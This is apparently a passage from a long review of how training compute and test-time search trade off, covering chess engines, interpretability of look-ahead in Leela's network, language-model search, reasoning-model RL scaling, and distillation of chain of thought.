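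It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from design alone. Leela-CF beat the convolutional network by 278 points with one evaluation and by 298 when evaluating every move, but this was not a controlled comparison, because Monroe and colleagues don't report that the older network trained on the same games. Their controlled test compared small networks that differed only in how they represented the relations between squares. The best method beat the simplest by 83 points, and a network using it could match the simplest method with about 60% of the parameters and computation.

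The comparison with DeepMind's networks doesn't separate the effect of design from the effect of data. Monroe and Chalmers trained their largest network on 500 million self-play games of about 200 positions each, while Ruoss and colleagues started from 10 million games between people. The training targets also differed, because Leela's networks learn to predict the results of games and the distribution of visits from a 600-node search. Monroe and colleagues found that it made almost no difference whether the network guiding those searches was convolutional or a transformer. They think the strength of the search matters far more than the network inside it.

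The network that played better alone also made the full engine stronger, but by a smaller margin. Leela searching with Leela-CF beat Leela searching with the convolutional network by over 100 points at three time limits. That is a large gain for a top engine (Stockfish gained about 46 in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17), but it is well under half the difference between the two networks without search. Search probably corrects some of the weaker network's mistakes, and strong engines draw many of their games, which narrows the rating differences between them.

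The project has since produced another network, BT5. Its file name, *BT5-1024x15x32h-rpe-swa-2647500.pb.gz*, indicates the same width, depth and number of attention heads as BT4. In a December 2025 forum thread with the file name as its title, a correspondence grandmaster asked whether there was good evidence that BT5 was stronger. BT5 has no published rating on the ChessBench scale.

Stockfish now learns from Leela. It uses a small, fast network to evaluate positions during its search, and according to the release notes for Stockfish 19, its developers train that network on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network has rescored. The Leela network is much larger and itself learned from Leela's search.

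### Does the network look ahead inside a single pass?

A network that plays well without search may be recognising patterns, or its layers may carry out something like a short search. If the layers search step by step, a deeper network should do better than a shallow one with the same number of parameters. Ruoss and colleagues tested this and found puzzle accuracy of 55% with 2 layers, 41% with 4, 80% with 8, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. Depth helped up to about 8 layers and not beyond. This is consistent with some step-by-step computation but does not demonstrate it.

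*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the internal workings of T82, the network that represents Leela in the DeepMind tournament. T82 is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, although Ruoss and colleagues describe it as convolutional. Because it keeps a separate set of activations (internal values) for each square, the researchers could examine what it stored on the squares where future moves would land.

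To get positions that require calculation, the researchers took 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded those that a smaller Leela network could solve and those that T82 got wrong. This left 22,500 puzzles. Each solution begins with a move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up, which they call the first, second and third moves.

The first experiment used activation patching. The researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that changed T82's choice a lot but the smaller network's very little. Such a change should affect calculation more than simple pattern recognition. They then ran T82 on the original board, but replaced the activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If T82's preference for the right move fell sharply, the replaced activations had held information it needed.

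Replacing the layer 10 activations of the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Doing the same to the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's own target, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

The researchers next looked for the parts of the network that carry this information. T82 has 360 attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. One head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square, where the network needs it to choose a move. The network's attention patterns contain about 1.5 million such connections. Setting this one to zero lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. This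 did more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together.

Other heads link squares according to how a particular piece moves, such as squares a knight's move apart. The researchers took the heads for the type of piece that would make the third move and stopped them from using information on that move's target square. The log-odds then fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. This suggests that T82 uses these heads to work out what the piece would do once it arrived there.

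Jenner and colleagues also trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read the third move from the activations. It found the move's target square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the same probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. A probe shows only that the information is present, but the patching and attention experiments show that the network uses it.

The evidence covers a narrow set of positions. Jenner and colleagues chose hard puzzles that T82 solves. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. They studied a single line of play and did not describe an algorithm, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives as a search does.

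*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) took up that last point and tested moves further ahead. The fifth move had a measurable effect in most types of puzzle. The probe could recover only weak information about the seventh, which is probably near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The head that links the third move's square to the first move's square also linked the fifth move's square to it, and the head responded to the same pattern of squares wherever that pattern occurred in the line. This looks more like a general mechanism than a set of rules for particular depths.

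To test whether the network considers alternative lines, Cruz picked 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, each of which the network chose about half the time. Disrupting the first-move square of one line made the network more likely to choose the other. Disrupting the third-move square often did the same, so the network's choice depended partly on what would follow each move. Cruz still could not rule out that the network was using sophisticated pattern matching rather than planning, and the two may not be clearly distinct when a network has learned both from the same games.

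Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, replaced Leela's layers with sparse substitutes, which activate only a few components at a time and are easier to interpret. They found what they call parallel reasoning and connect it to the network's policy output, which scores every move at once. MCTS examines lines one simulation after another, so if their interpretation is right, the network's internal look-ahead is organised quite differently from the search it learned from.

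### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

The network doesn't always play what it calculates. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the logit lens to the same Leela network. They passed the activations after each layer straight to the policy output, skipping all later layers. This gave a playable policy for every layer, and they entered all these policies in a tournament.

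| Policy read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Final layer (14) | 2268 |

Strength rose quickly in the first few layers, barely moved in the middle and then more than doubled over the last four. The final layer alone added about 600 points. (In a related result, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that a chess network with fixed weights relies on deeper attention layers when its skill setting is higher.)

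In some puzzles, though, the last layers made the answer worse. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer ranked the right move first but the full network chose another. Nearly half end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. When the researchers repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles, they still found look-ahead. The third move's square still had an outsized effect, and a probe identified the third move in up to 79% of cases, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solves.

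The correct moves in these puzzles were mostly aggressive, and 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, but the network chose a quiet move in 68% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's policy weighted features such as the safety of its own king and threats against the opponent, and found that the policy became more cautious in the later layers. They then pushed the activations in layer 13 in the opposite direction, so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set of 10,000, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost.

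To check whether the training target was the cause, the researchers also ran the original self-play search on the forgotten puzzles. It put 93% of its visits on the correct move, so training on those positions would have taught the network the solution. Such positions were probably too rare in self-play. Cautious moves are usually right in ordinary games, and the network also chose them in these puzzles, where they were wrong.

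Part of the gap between the raw network and search therefore comes from the network giving too little weight to answers it has already computed, rather than from a limit on what a single pass can compute. A better training distribution might fix this without extra layers or search, although the researchers tested the cause in only one network. Search also recovers the forgotten puzzles, but the cautious final layer slows it down, because search gives fewer visits to moves that the policy rates as unlikely. A search that used the policy from the layer before the final one needed a smaller budget on these puzzles but a larger one on puzzles that the full network already solves.

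### Search around a language model and search in its own text

The networks described so far return a move or a score. A language model can also write out a search as text and then use the results. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares this internal search with external search, in which a separate algorithm runs the search and calls the model.

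Their model, called MAV, has 2.7 billion parameters and the same architecture as Google's Gemini models, but they trained it only on text records of four games: chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. Given a position, it writes a list of legal moves with a win probability for each, then names the best one. A single call covers every candidate, whereas Ruoss and colleagues' program runs its network separately for each. That call still takes many forward passes, one for each token the model writes. MAV also learned to pick Stockfish's preferred move in won positions, so it can finish games without calling an engine.

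In external search, a separate program runs MCTS and calls the model whenever it reaches a new position. The model supplies move probabilities and values, as AlphaZero's network does. For chess it also writes out the position that follows each move, so the search doesn't need a program that knows the rules. If the model's output doesn't follow the required format, the search drops that branch. The model rarely made errors, naming a legal move 99.6% of the time even on positions unlike anything in real play.

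| Simulations per move | Chess Elo |
|---|---|
| None (MAV alone) | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

These ratings use a different scale, tied to published ratings of Stockfish at several strengths, so they can't be compared with the 2299 in the ChessBench tournament. On the new scale, Ruoss and colleagues' network scored 2926, about the same as MAV alone. The best Stockfish player, with two seconds per move, scored 3474. Schultz and colleagues warn that their searching players would be too slow for the blitz speeds the scale assumes.

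In chess, each doubling of simulations between 100 and 2,000 added about 51 rating points. In Hex, which the study tested up to 500 simulations, each doubling added about 71 points, though on the study's internal rating scale. In Connect Four, 100 simulations added 244 points on the internal scale to the model's play without search, a much larger gain than in chess.

In internal search, the model searches without an outside program. Schultz and colleagues used Stockfish to help build small search trees, expanding up to five moves at each position to a depth of up to three, and wrote each tree out as a line of text. They trained MAV further on a mixture of these trees and ordinary examples. The model learned to write a tree of the requested size, evaluate its positions, carry the results back to the start and choose a move, all in one response. Unlike ChessBench, which trains a network on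 the results of a search, these examples train the model to carry out the search itself, so it still does that computation at run time.

In one test position, the model first ranked a queen move highest, but after writing out its three best candidates one step further, it switched to the only winning move. It produced a tree of the right shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. Its playing strength rose with the number of tokens it used, up to trees four moves wide and two deep.

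The study doesn't establish which kind of search uses computation better. It measures external search in simulations, each of which requires the model to write a list of moves, and internal search in tokens. The researchers also ended games differently in the internal search tests, stopping once one side had an advantage of 12 pawns, because the model had not learned the quickest wins from its search trees and sometimes moved aimlessly when it was winning. Both methods also depend on an engine to label training positions accurately, and Schultz and colleagues say it is an open question how to design a good value function for general conversation.

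## Reasoning models: more training or more thinking

A chess program can tell from the rules when it has won, but a language model answering a maths question usually has no such check. It can write more text or make more attempts, but it then needs a method for choosing the right attempt, and that method can be wrong. How much test-time compute helps a language model depends on how reliable that method is and on whether training has taught the model to use a long chain of thought.

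### Ways to use more compute on one answer

The simplest way for a model to think more at run time is to write a longer chain of thought, which adds serial depth. A model can also write many answers independently and select one, either by majority vote or with a verifier, a second model that estimates whether an answer is correct. Best-of-N means taking the highest-scoring of N answers. The model can write the answers in parallel, so best-of-N uses more compute but hardly more time.

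Tree search also scores unfinished answers, using a process reward model that rates each step, so it can drop weak ones and extend promising ones. Beam search, a common version, keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, samples several next steps for each, scores them all and keeps the best.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared these methods in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They trained the model to revise its own answers in sequence instead of writing a longer chain of thought. To train the process reward model, they continued solutions many times from each step and recorded how often the continuations reached the right answer, much as Tesauro and Galperin's backgammon program evaluated moves by playing games out.

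Beam search beat best-of-N with a few attempts per problem, but with up to 256 attempts it often fell behind, and on the easier problems it got worse as the budget grew. The search had started to find solutions that the judge scored highly but that were not good. Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive steps with no content, and others were only one or two steps long. Lookahead search, the closest of the methods to MCTS, continues the solution from each candidate step before scoring that step. It generally did worst for the same compute.

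Revising answers in sequence narrowly beat sampling them in parallel, although when revising, the model changed about 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones and still needed a judge to pick among the versions. Revision alone worked best on easy problems, and a mixture of revision and fresh attempts worked best on harder ones. By choosing the method according to difficulty, Snell and colleagues matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute (16 samples instead of 64 with search, 64 instead of 256 with revisions). That saving leaves out the 2,048 samples they used to grade each problem's difficulty.

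### The first exchange rates

Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated exchange rates for language models in 2023, before reasoning models existed. The rates depended on the technique.

- Training a small model for longer than usual could save a factor of 10 in inference compute for about 100 times the training compute.
- Sampling many programs and filtering them, as DeepMind's AlphaCode did in programming contests, could save a factor of 10 in training compute for about 30 times the inference compute.
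- When a cheap and reliable check exists, such as a formal proof checker, a million times the inference compute could replace about a thousand times the training compute.

They could not give a range for chain of thought, because at the time a model either used it or didn't.

Snell and colleagues asked a narrower question. Given a fixed total budget, is it better to train a model about 14 times larger, or to keep the small one and let it use the difference at test time? Let X be the small model's training compute and Y the compute for all the answers it will ever give. A model with M times the parameters multiplies both by M. For the same total, the small model can multiply its inference compute by

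M + (M − 1)·X/Y.

Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so X/Y is about three times the ratio of training tokens to generated tokens. With M = 14, the allowance depends heavily on how much people will use the model.

| Tokens generated for each training token | Inference compute allowed to the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 260 times the normal amount |
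| 0.79 | about 63 times |
| 22 | about 16 times |

The small model did better on easy and medium problems and under light use, while the larger model did better on hard problems and under heavy use. None of the test-time methods made much progress on the hardest fifth of the problems. With Erdil's figures for OpenAI, the allowance would be about 25 times, which is towards the end of the table that favours the larger model.

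The comparison was uneven. The larger model answered each problem only once, and it had been scaled up only in parameters, with the same amount of training data. The small model had special training in revising and judging maths solutions. The test also covers only two model sizes, so it doesn't give a rate like Jones's, in which ten times the training replaces a 15-fold search.

### What reinforcement learning added

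In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first of its reasoning models. To build such a model, developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pre-training. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The model learns to write long chains of thought in which it tries approaches, identifies mistakes and starts again. Much of what Snell and colleagues had built around a model now happens within a single response, whose length developers can vary.

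In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from the extra thinking. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the model Ord took to be its starting point, the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. Sonnet 3.7's accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes, and Ord extended that line back to the length of the older model's answers. At that length, the gap between the line and the older model's accuracy is the gain from RL. The rest of the improvement comes from writing answers up to 30 times as long.

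| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited about half the gain to each source. They compared the older model with Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking switched off. Even then, Sonnet 3.7 wrote answers about twice as long, so their comparison counted some of the gain from length as a gain from training.

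Ord's split depends on the order of the two steps. Ord first adds the RL training at the old output length, then increases the length. In the reverse order, the older model would first write 30 times as much. If it couldn't make use of the extra length, it would gain nothing, and the split would credit RL with all 34 points on MATH. The data include no such run, so the 82% is best read as the share of the gain that a user has to pay for on every question, which was Ord's main concern.

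### How Ord read OpenAI's curves

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord next asked what further RL would achieve, using two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. Both show accuracy on AIME, an American math competition for high-school students, one against RL compute and the other against test-time compute. OpenAI had left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but a later version of the charts includes relative ones, and each of these axes covers a factor of about 100.

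Raising test-time compute a hundredfold increased accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. Raising RL compute a hundredfold increased it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Because RL compute adds about half as much accuracy per tenfold increase, matching the gain from 100 times the test-time compute takes about 10,000 times the RL compute. Ten times the RL compute gives about the same gain as three times the test-time compute.

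The 10,000 figure is rounded. At exactly 16.5 points per factor of ten, gaining 60 points would take about 4,300 times as much RL. A later OpenAI chart shows scores rising from 26% to 88% across o1 and its successor, o3, over four factors of ten, which implies about 7,400 times as much.

Ord checked the rule on other charts. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1, and o3 needs about a third as many tokens to match o1's scores. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on a test of software repairs and on GPQA Diamond. The second comparison is a weaker check because Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and assumed another tenfold increase. Neither comparison separates the effect of RL from any other improvements OpenAI made between models.

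Ord then extended the rule to pre-training. Each new generation of GPT models up to GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the last. Ord cites Jones, and also Villalobos and Atkinson, for the claim that this is equivalent to about 1,000 times the test-time compute, which by the RL rule is equivalent to a millionfold increase in RL. But Jones's rate gives 15², or 225, times the test-time compute, and so an RL increase of about 50,000 times, which is 20 times smaller. Both RL estimates extend a trend far beyond the data.

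At first, developers could scale up RL with little extra compute because they had started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, ten times the RL takes total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, as a chart from xAI suggests it did for Grok 4 in July 2025, ten times the RL means 5.5 times the total. Ord expected one more jump in reasoning after GPT-5 from RL that added little to total compute, and then most gains to come from longer chains of thought, which users pay for on every question.

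The original version of Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* ended by suggesting that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. After readers objected, Ord agreed that the line sounded stronger than intended. In the November version, Ord wrote that developers "may be losing" that ability, and allowed that 10 or 100 times more RL might still bring a jump or two.

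It is unclear why RL scales so slowly. Ord links it to how little the model learns from each attempt, and estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training. But a constant inefficiency would move the whole line to the right without making it less steep. Ord accepted this point and suggested a better explanation. If chains of thought grow steadily longer as RL proceeds, each training step takes more compute than the last, and 100 times the compute allows only about ten times as many steps. This alone would halve the slope if the gains depend on the number of steps. It would also mean that developers could improve the rate by keeping the chains short.

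### Substitutes or complements

The main objection to Ord's rule is that it treats RL and thinking time as interchangeable, even though RL makes long thinking useful. Applied without limit, the rule would imply that a network fresh from pre-training could match a model with 10,000 times the RL by thinking 100 times as long. In practice, such a network stops improving well before that. More RL raises the level of performance a model can reach by thinking longer, and some tasks are beyond a model with less RL no matter how long it thinks.

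Ord doesn't dispute this, and had already written that RL taught Sonnet 3.7 to use chains of thought 30 times longer. But Ord replies that a developer who pays for more RL gets most of the benefit only by also paying for longer chains at every use, so RL doesn't avoid rising inference bills. On this reading, the two sides agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether the bills will hold back progress.

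Erdil's rule for minimizing total compute suggests that a poor exchange rate between RL and inference lowers the best amount of RL but still leaves it substantial. If it takes a 100-fold increase in RL compute to replace a 10-fold increase in inference compute, RL should get about a third of the combined compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts that more thinking is often better value than more training for tasks a model can already solve. It disputes the figure of 10,000 and the idea that high inference costs will last.

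The first dispute is about Ord's data, two slopes he read from a few points on a company's chart with the numbers removed. The slope for RL also varies with the method. In one study of RL scaling, a newer algorithm gained accuracy more than twice as fast as GRPO, a common one, though at much smaller scales than o1. Doubling RL's slope would be enough for it to match inference in Ord's comparison. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient in 2024, when it was a tiny part of the cost. Epoch AI thinks later methods have probably improved the slope, but gives no measurement of this for frontier models.

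The second dispute concerns cost. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the bill fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, as smaller models learn to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, chains of thought get shorter, and hardware improves. At 10 times a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it could cost $500 two years later.

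Other estimates of the rate range widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) counts the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price of a token, because reasoning models often have cheap tokens but use many of them. It finds a fall closer to 10-fold than 1,000-fold. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) also prices whole benchmark runs and finds a median fall of 73-fold a year. That median is weak evidence, since a weighted average of the same data gives 32,000-fold, or 27-fold without one outlying level of ability.

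Falling costs don't fully answer Ord, who worried about the cost of the best performance available at any time and had already allowed for efficiency gains of about threefold a year. Ord reckoned that someone who pays about $1 a day for AI might go up to $10 but not to $1,000, so for most people thinking time could rise about tenfold and after that only as fast as efficiency improved. Ord thought that coding and other industrial uses might support higher prices. Critics answered that a model able to do longer tasks is worth much more to its users. Epoch AI adds that the important measure is cost relative to paying a person for the same work. It also warns that its own trend may slow, since very small models may never be good general agents and heavily distilled ones do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

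### Fourteen times the tokens

The most direct recent comparison of training and thinking comes from a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose technical governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Such a limit would be easy to get around if people could make up for less training by running a model for longer. For the project, Ruiloba Portilla collected public benchmark results, grouped models by estimated training compute, and averaged the ten best scores in each range of token use.

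To score 0.70 on GPQA Diamond, models in the group labelled 10e24 needed 1.6 million output tokens and those in the 10e25 group needed 111,300, a ratio of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. The post gives 1.4 orders, which would be a factor of 25, and rounding in the 1.6 million can't account for the difference. The corrected figure also weakens the post's claim that its result matches that of Villalobos and Atkinson, whose rate for sampling was about 30 to 10.

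Using 14.4 times as many tokens takes the smaller model less than 14.4 times the compute, because each of its tokens takes less computation. Under the usual recipe for pre-training, a model with ten times the training compute has about 3.2 times the parameters. The smaller model would then use 14.4/3.2, or about 4.5 times the inference compute. Many newer models activate only part of the network for each token, which narrows the difference in compute per token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b, but it activates only about 1.4 times as many parameters per token (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). With that ratio, the smaller model would use about ten times the inference compute.

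The figures can't support an estimate much more precise than a range of 4.5 to 10. Ruiloba Portilla notes that the training compute of most closed models is an estimate. Each group spans a factor of about three in training compute, so two models from groups a factor of ten apart could differ by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 32. The curves also join different models at different token counts, rather than showing one model made to think longer, so a newer model with better training methods may appear alongside an older one with the same training compute.

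The gpt-oss pair allows a cleaner test because OpenAI released the two models together and each has several effort settings. The larger model scored higher at every setting. On SciCode, a hard set of scientific programming problems, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which is easier, the smaller model gained more. This fits what Snell and colleagues found in 2024. Thinking longer can make up for less training on problems within a model's reach, while on harder problems training increases how much each extra token helps. The comparison uses two effort settings per model, so the factor of five is rough.

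Studies of agents have found similar results. METR (2026), which measures what AI agents can do, quotes McFadyen and colleagues (2026), who compared how successive models improve with more inference compute. They found that newer models gained mainly by completing tasks that older ones could not, and by doing so more reliably, and less through efficiency. METR also quotes a study of simulated cyberattacks in which newer models improved faster at the start and were more likely to keep going where older ones got stuck.

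### Why more attempts stop helping

A model is much better at producing a right answer somewhere among many attempts than at recognising it. Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) found that the share of problems solved by at least one sample kept rising as the number of samples grew 10,000-fold. When no automatic check was available and answers were chosen by majority vote or with a reward model, accuracy stopped improving after several hundred samples. With a check, the gains can continue far beyond that. AlphaCode, for example, solved almost none of its problems at the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

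Even with perfect scoring, the gains from sampling more answers would slow. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, found that the highest scores a reward model gives to a language model's answers follow the upper tail of a normal distribution. The best of N answers then has an expected score of μ + σ·E(N), where μ and σ describe that tail and E(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. E(N) is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. To save compute, Li and colleagues sample a few completions from each of several partial answers, estimate the tail for each, and use the remaining compute on the most promising one.

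A higher score is also not the same as a better answer. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, model a beam search choosing among n candidates, of which one is correct. The judge's scores contain random noise of size σ, and the correct candidate is truly better by Δ. The more wrong candidates there are, the likelier it is that one gets a lucky score. The best wrong score rises by about σ·√(2·ln(n − 1)), and it catches up with the correct candidate when n reaches

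n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

This happens with fewer than three candidates if Δ equals σ, about eight if Δ is twice σ, and about 91 if Δ is three times σ. A modest improvement in the judge therefore allows a much wider search.

The test used 5,975 questions from ten subjects, three small models, and beams of one to four partial solutions. The judge was either perplexity, which measures how unlikely the model's text is under its own predictions and needs no extra training, or a process reward model. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with no search and with a beam of four.

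| Model | Perplexity as judge | Process reward model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3 → 71.4 | 71.7 → 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 → 54.3 | 59.2 → 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4 → 38.5 | 42.3 → 51.2 |

Wider search helped all three models by up to 8.9 points when used with the trained judge, but hurt two of them when used with perplexity. These losses are uncertain, since Llama's drop of 5.4 points is only about one and a half times its standard error.

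Random noise can't fully explain those losses. If a judge makes random errors but still rates correct answers higher on average, its top-scoring candidate is at least as likely to be correct as one drawn at random, however many candidates there are. The search can do worse than a single attempt only if the judge systematically scores some wrong answers above correct ones. Dalal and colleagues examined 25 problems that a single attempt got right and the wide search got wrong, and found that the wrong solution consistently had the better score.

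Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured this preference directly. They had models judge their own answers many times over and looked at every pair of one right and one wrong answer. If the judge puts the wrong one first with probability p, the error splits into two parts,

p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first part is squared bias, and the second is variance, or inconsistency between one judgement and the next. Averaging over many judgements removes the variance but can make the bias worse. With enough repetitions, the averaged judgement will be right for a pair that the judge gets wrong 30% of the time, but almost always wrong for a pair that it gets wrong 70% of the time.

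In experiments on maths, code and puzzles, with models of 4 and 20 billion parameters, the variance kept falling as the judge used more compute, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. By extrapolation, bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining error. The best method scores random groups of four answers together. It picked a correct answer from 128 candidates less often than the candidates included one, and the gap averaged 14.3 percentage points. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight attempts at command-line tasks, the gap levelled off at about 9 points.

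Combining answers can go wrong in the same way. Buvanesh and colleagues tested a method that shows the model a sample of its earlier answers and asks for better ones, over ten rounds. Raising the number of answers per round from 8 to 128 took about 16 times the compute and lowered accuracy on coding problems by 6 points. On one problem, 5.8% of the first answers included a call to a tool that the test didn't allow. The model copied this mistake from the earlier answers it was shown, and by the last round 40% of answers contained it. Discarding the worst-scoring half after every round almost eliminated the mistake and raised accuracy on that problem from 40% to 87%.

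A better judge of which attempt is right would help current models considerably. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests agents working at a command line, GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 13.0 percentage points higher when any of five attempts counts than when it has only one, and Claude Fable 5.1's is 20.9 points higher. Buvanesh and colleagues found in a preliminary experiment that using a different model as the judge can reduce the bias of a model judging its own answers, since the two models make different mistakes. Compute used to train a better judge makes every later attempt more useful, so the judge's training is also part of the trade between training and thinking at run time.

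### Current models at different effort settings

Developers now sell the same model at several levels of effort, so outsiders can measure how much one model gains from thinking longer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at all five of its effort settings in September. From the lowest setting to the highest, output tokens rose about elevenfold, from 13.1 million to 143.7 million, and the score on the company's Intelligence Index rose from 58 to 66. Going from the second-highest setting to the highest added one point and raised the cost per task by 38%, from $2.72 to $3.76.

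Claude Opus 5 shows larger differences on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark scored by Elo. According to The Decoder, it reached 1,223 at low effort and 1,470 at medium, which gives medium an expected score of about 81% against low. The three higher settings did better still, at $10.41, $14.26 and $17.79 a task. The cheapest of those three beat the older Claude Fable 5, which cost $22.30 a task. Anthropic evidently replaced some of Fable 5's test-time compute with better training, although prices are a loose guide to compute and Anthropic doesn't publish how much training either model had.

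Model rankings also depend on the effort setting. Opus 5 fell slightly below GLM-5.2 at low effort but easily beat it at higher effort. In its July review, Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5 gave better value than Fable 5 at the top of the scale but was just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models at lower effort.

Running a model at different effort settings gives a different curve from stopping a single long run at various points. METR points out that an agent may choose a different strategy if it knows its budget in advance, much as a person plans a week's work differently from a day's. A model at low effort might skip checking and commit to an answer early, while the first tenth of a high-effort run may contain no answer.

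## Language models trained to answer without writing out the steps

A long chain of thought uses compute on every question, so researchers have tried to train language models to give the same answers without one. This is a form of distillation in which the teacher and the student are usually the same network. The network first answers by writing out its steps or calling itself several times, and is then trained to produce those final answers directly. Chess networks trained on Stockfish's scores fell well short of Stockfish at every size, while language models have matched or beaten their teachers on some tasks and learned almost nothing on others.

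### Removing the steps a few at a time

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an early method. A teacher model writes out its steps, and a second network, the emulator, learns to predict the teacher's internal states from the question alone. A student model answers using those predictions instead of written steps. When trained this way, GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer network with 117 million parameters, correctly multiplied 97% of pairs of four-digit numbers but only 10% of pairs of five-digit numbers.

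Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, did without the emulator. They first trained a network to write out long multiplication, so that for 12 × 34 it writes 48 + 360 and then 408. Then they deleted tokens from the start of the working in the training examples, trained the network further, deleted more, and carried on until only the question and the answer remained. At the point where s tokens have gone, training reduces

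−log P(y, z_(s+1), …, z_m | x),

where x is the question, z₁ to z_m are the tokens of the working and y is the answer. The network has to do the missing work internally before the first token it still writes. The teacher is therefore the same network at an earlier stage of training.

The table gives accuracy in percent. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths word problems.

| Task and network | Writing the steps | Trained on answers only | Steps removed gradually | Tokens of working saved |
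|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-digit products, GPT-2 Small | 100 | 1 | 95 | 74 |
| 9-digit products, GPT-2 Small | 100 | 0 | 99 | 246 |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 41 | 13 | 30 | about 24 |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 74 | 28 | 31 | about 24 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 68 | 38 | 51 | about 24 |

The student trained on nine-digit numbers answered 11 times as fast as its teacher and was one percentage point less accurate. On GSM8K, the students kept between 7% (Phi-3) and 61% (GPT-2 Small) of the advantage of writing out the steps, although those steps are only a tenth as long as the ones for nine-digit numbers. The Mistral student scored 51%, compared with 44% for GPT-4 when answering directly. On eleven-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small could not learn to skip all of the steps, but a version that still wrote some of them got over 70% right at four times the teacher's speed.

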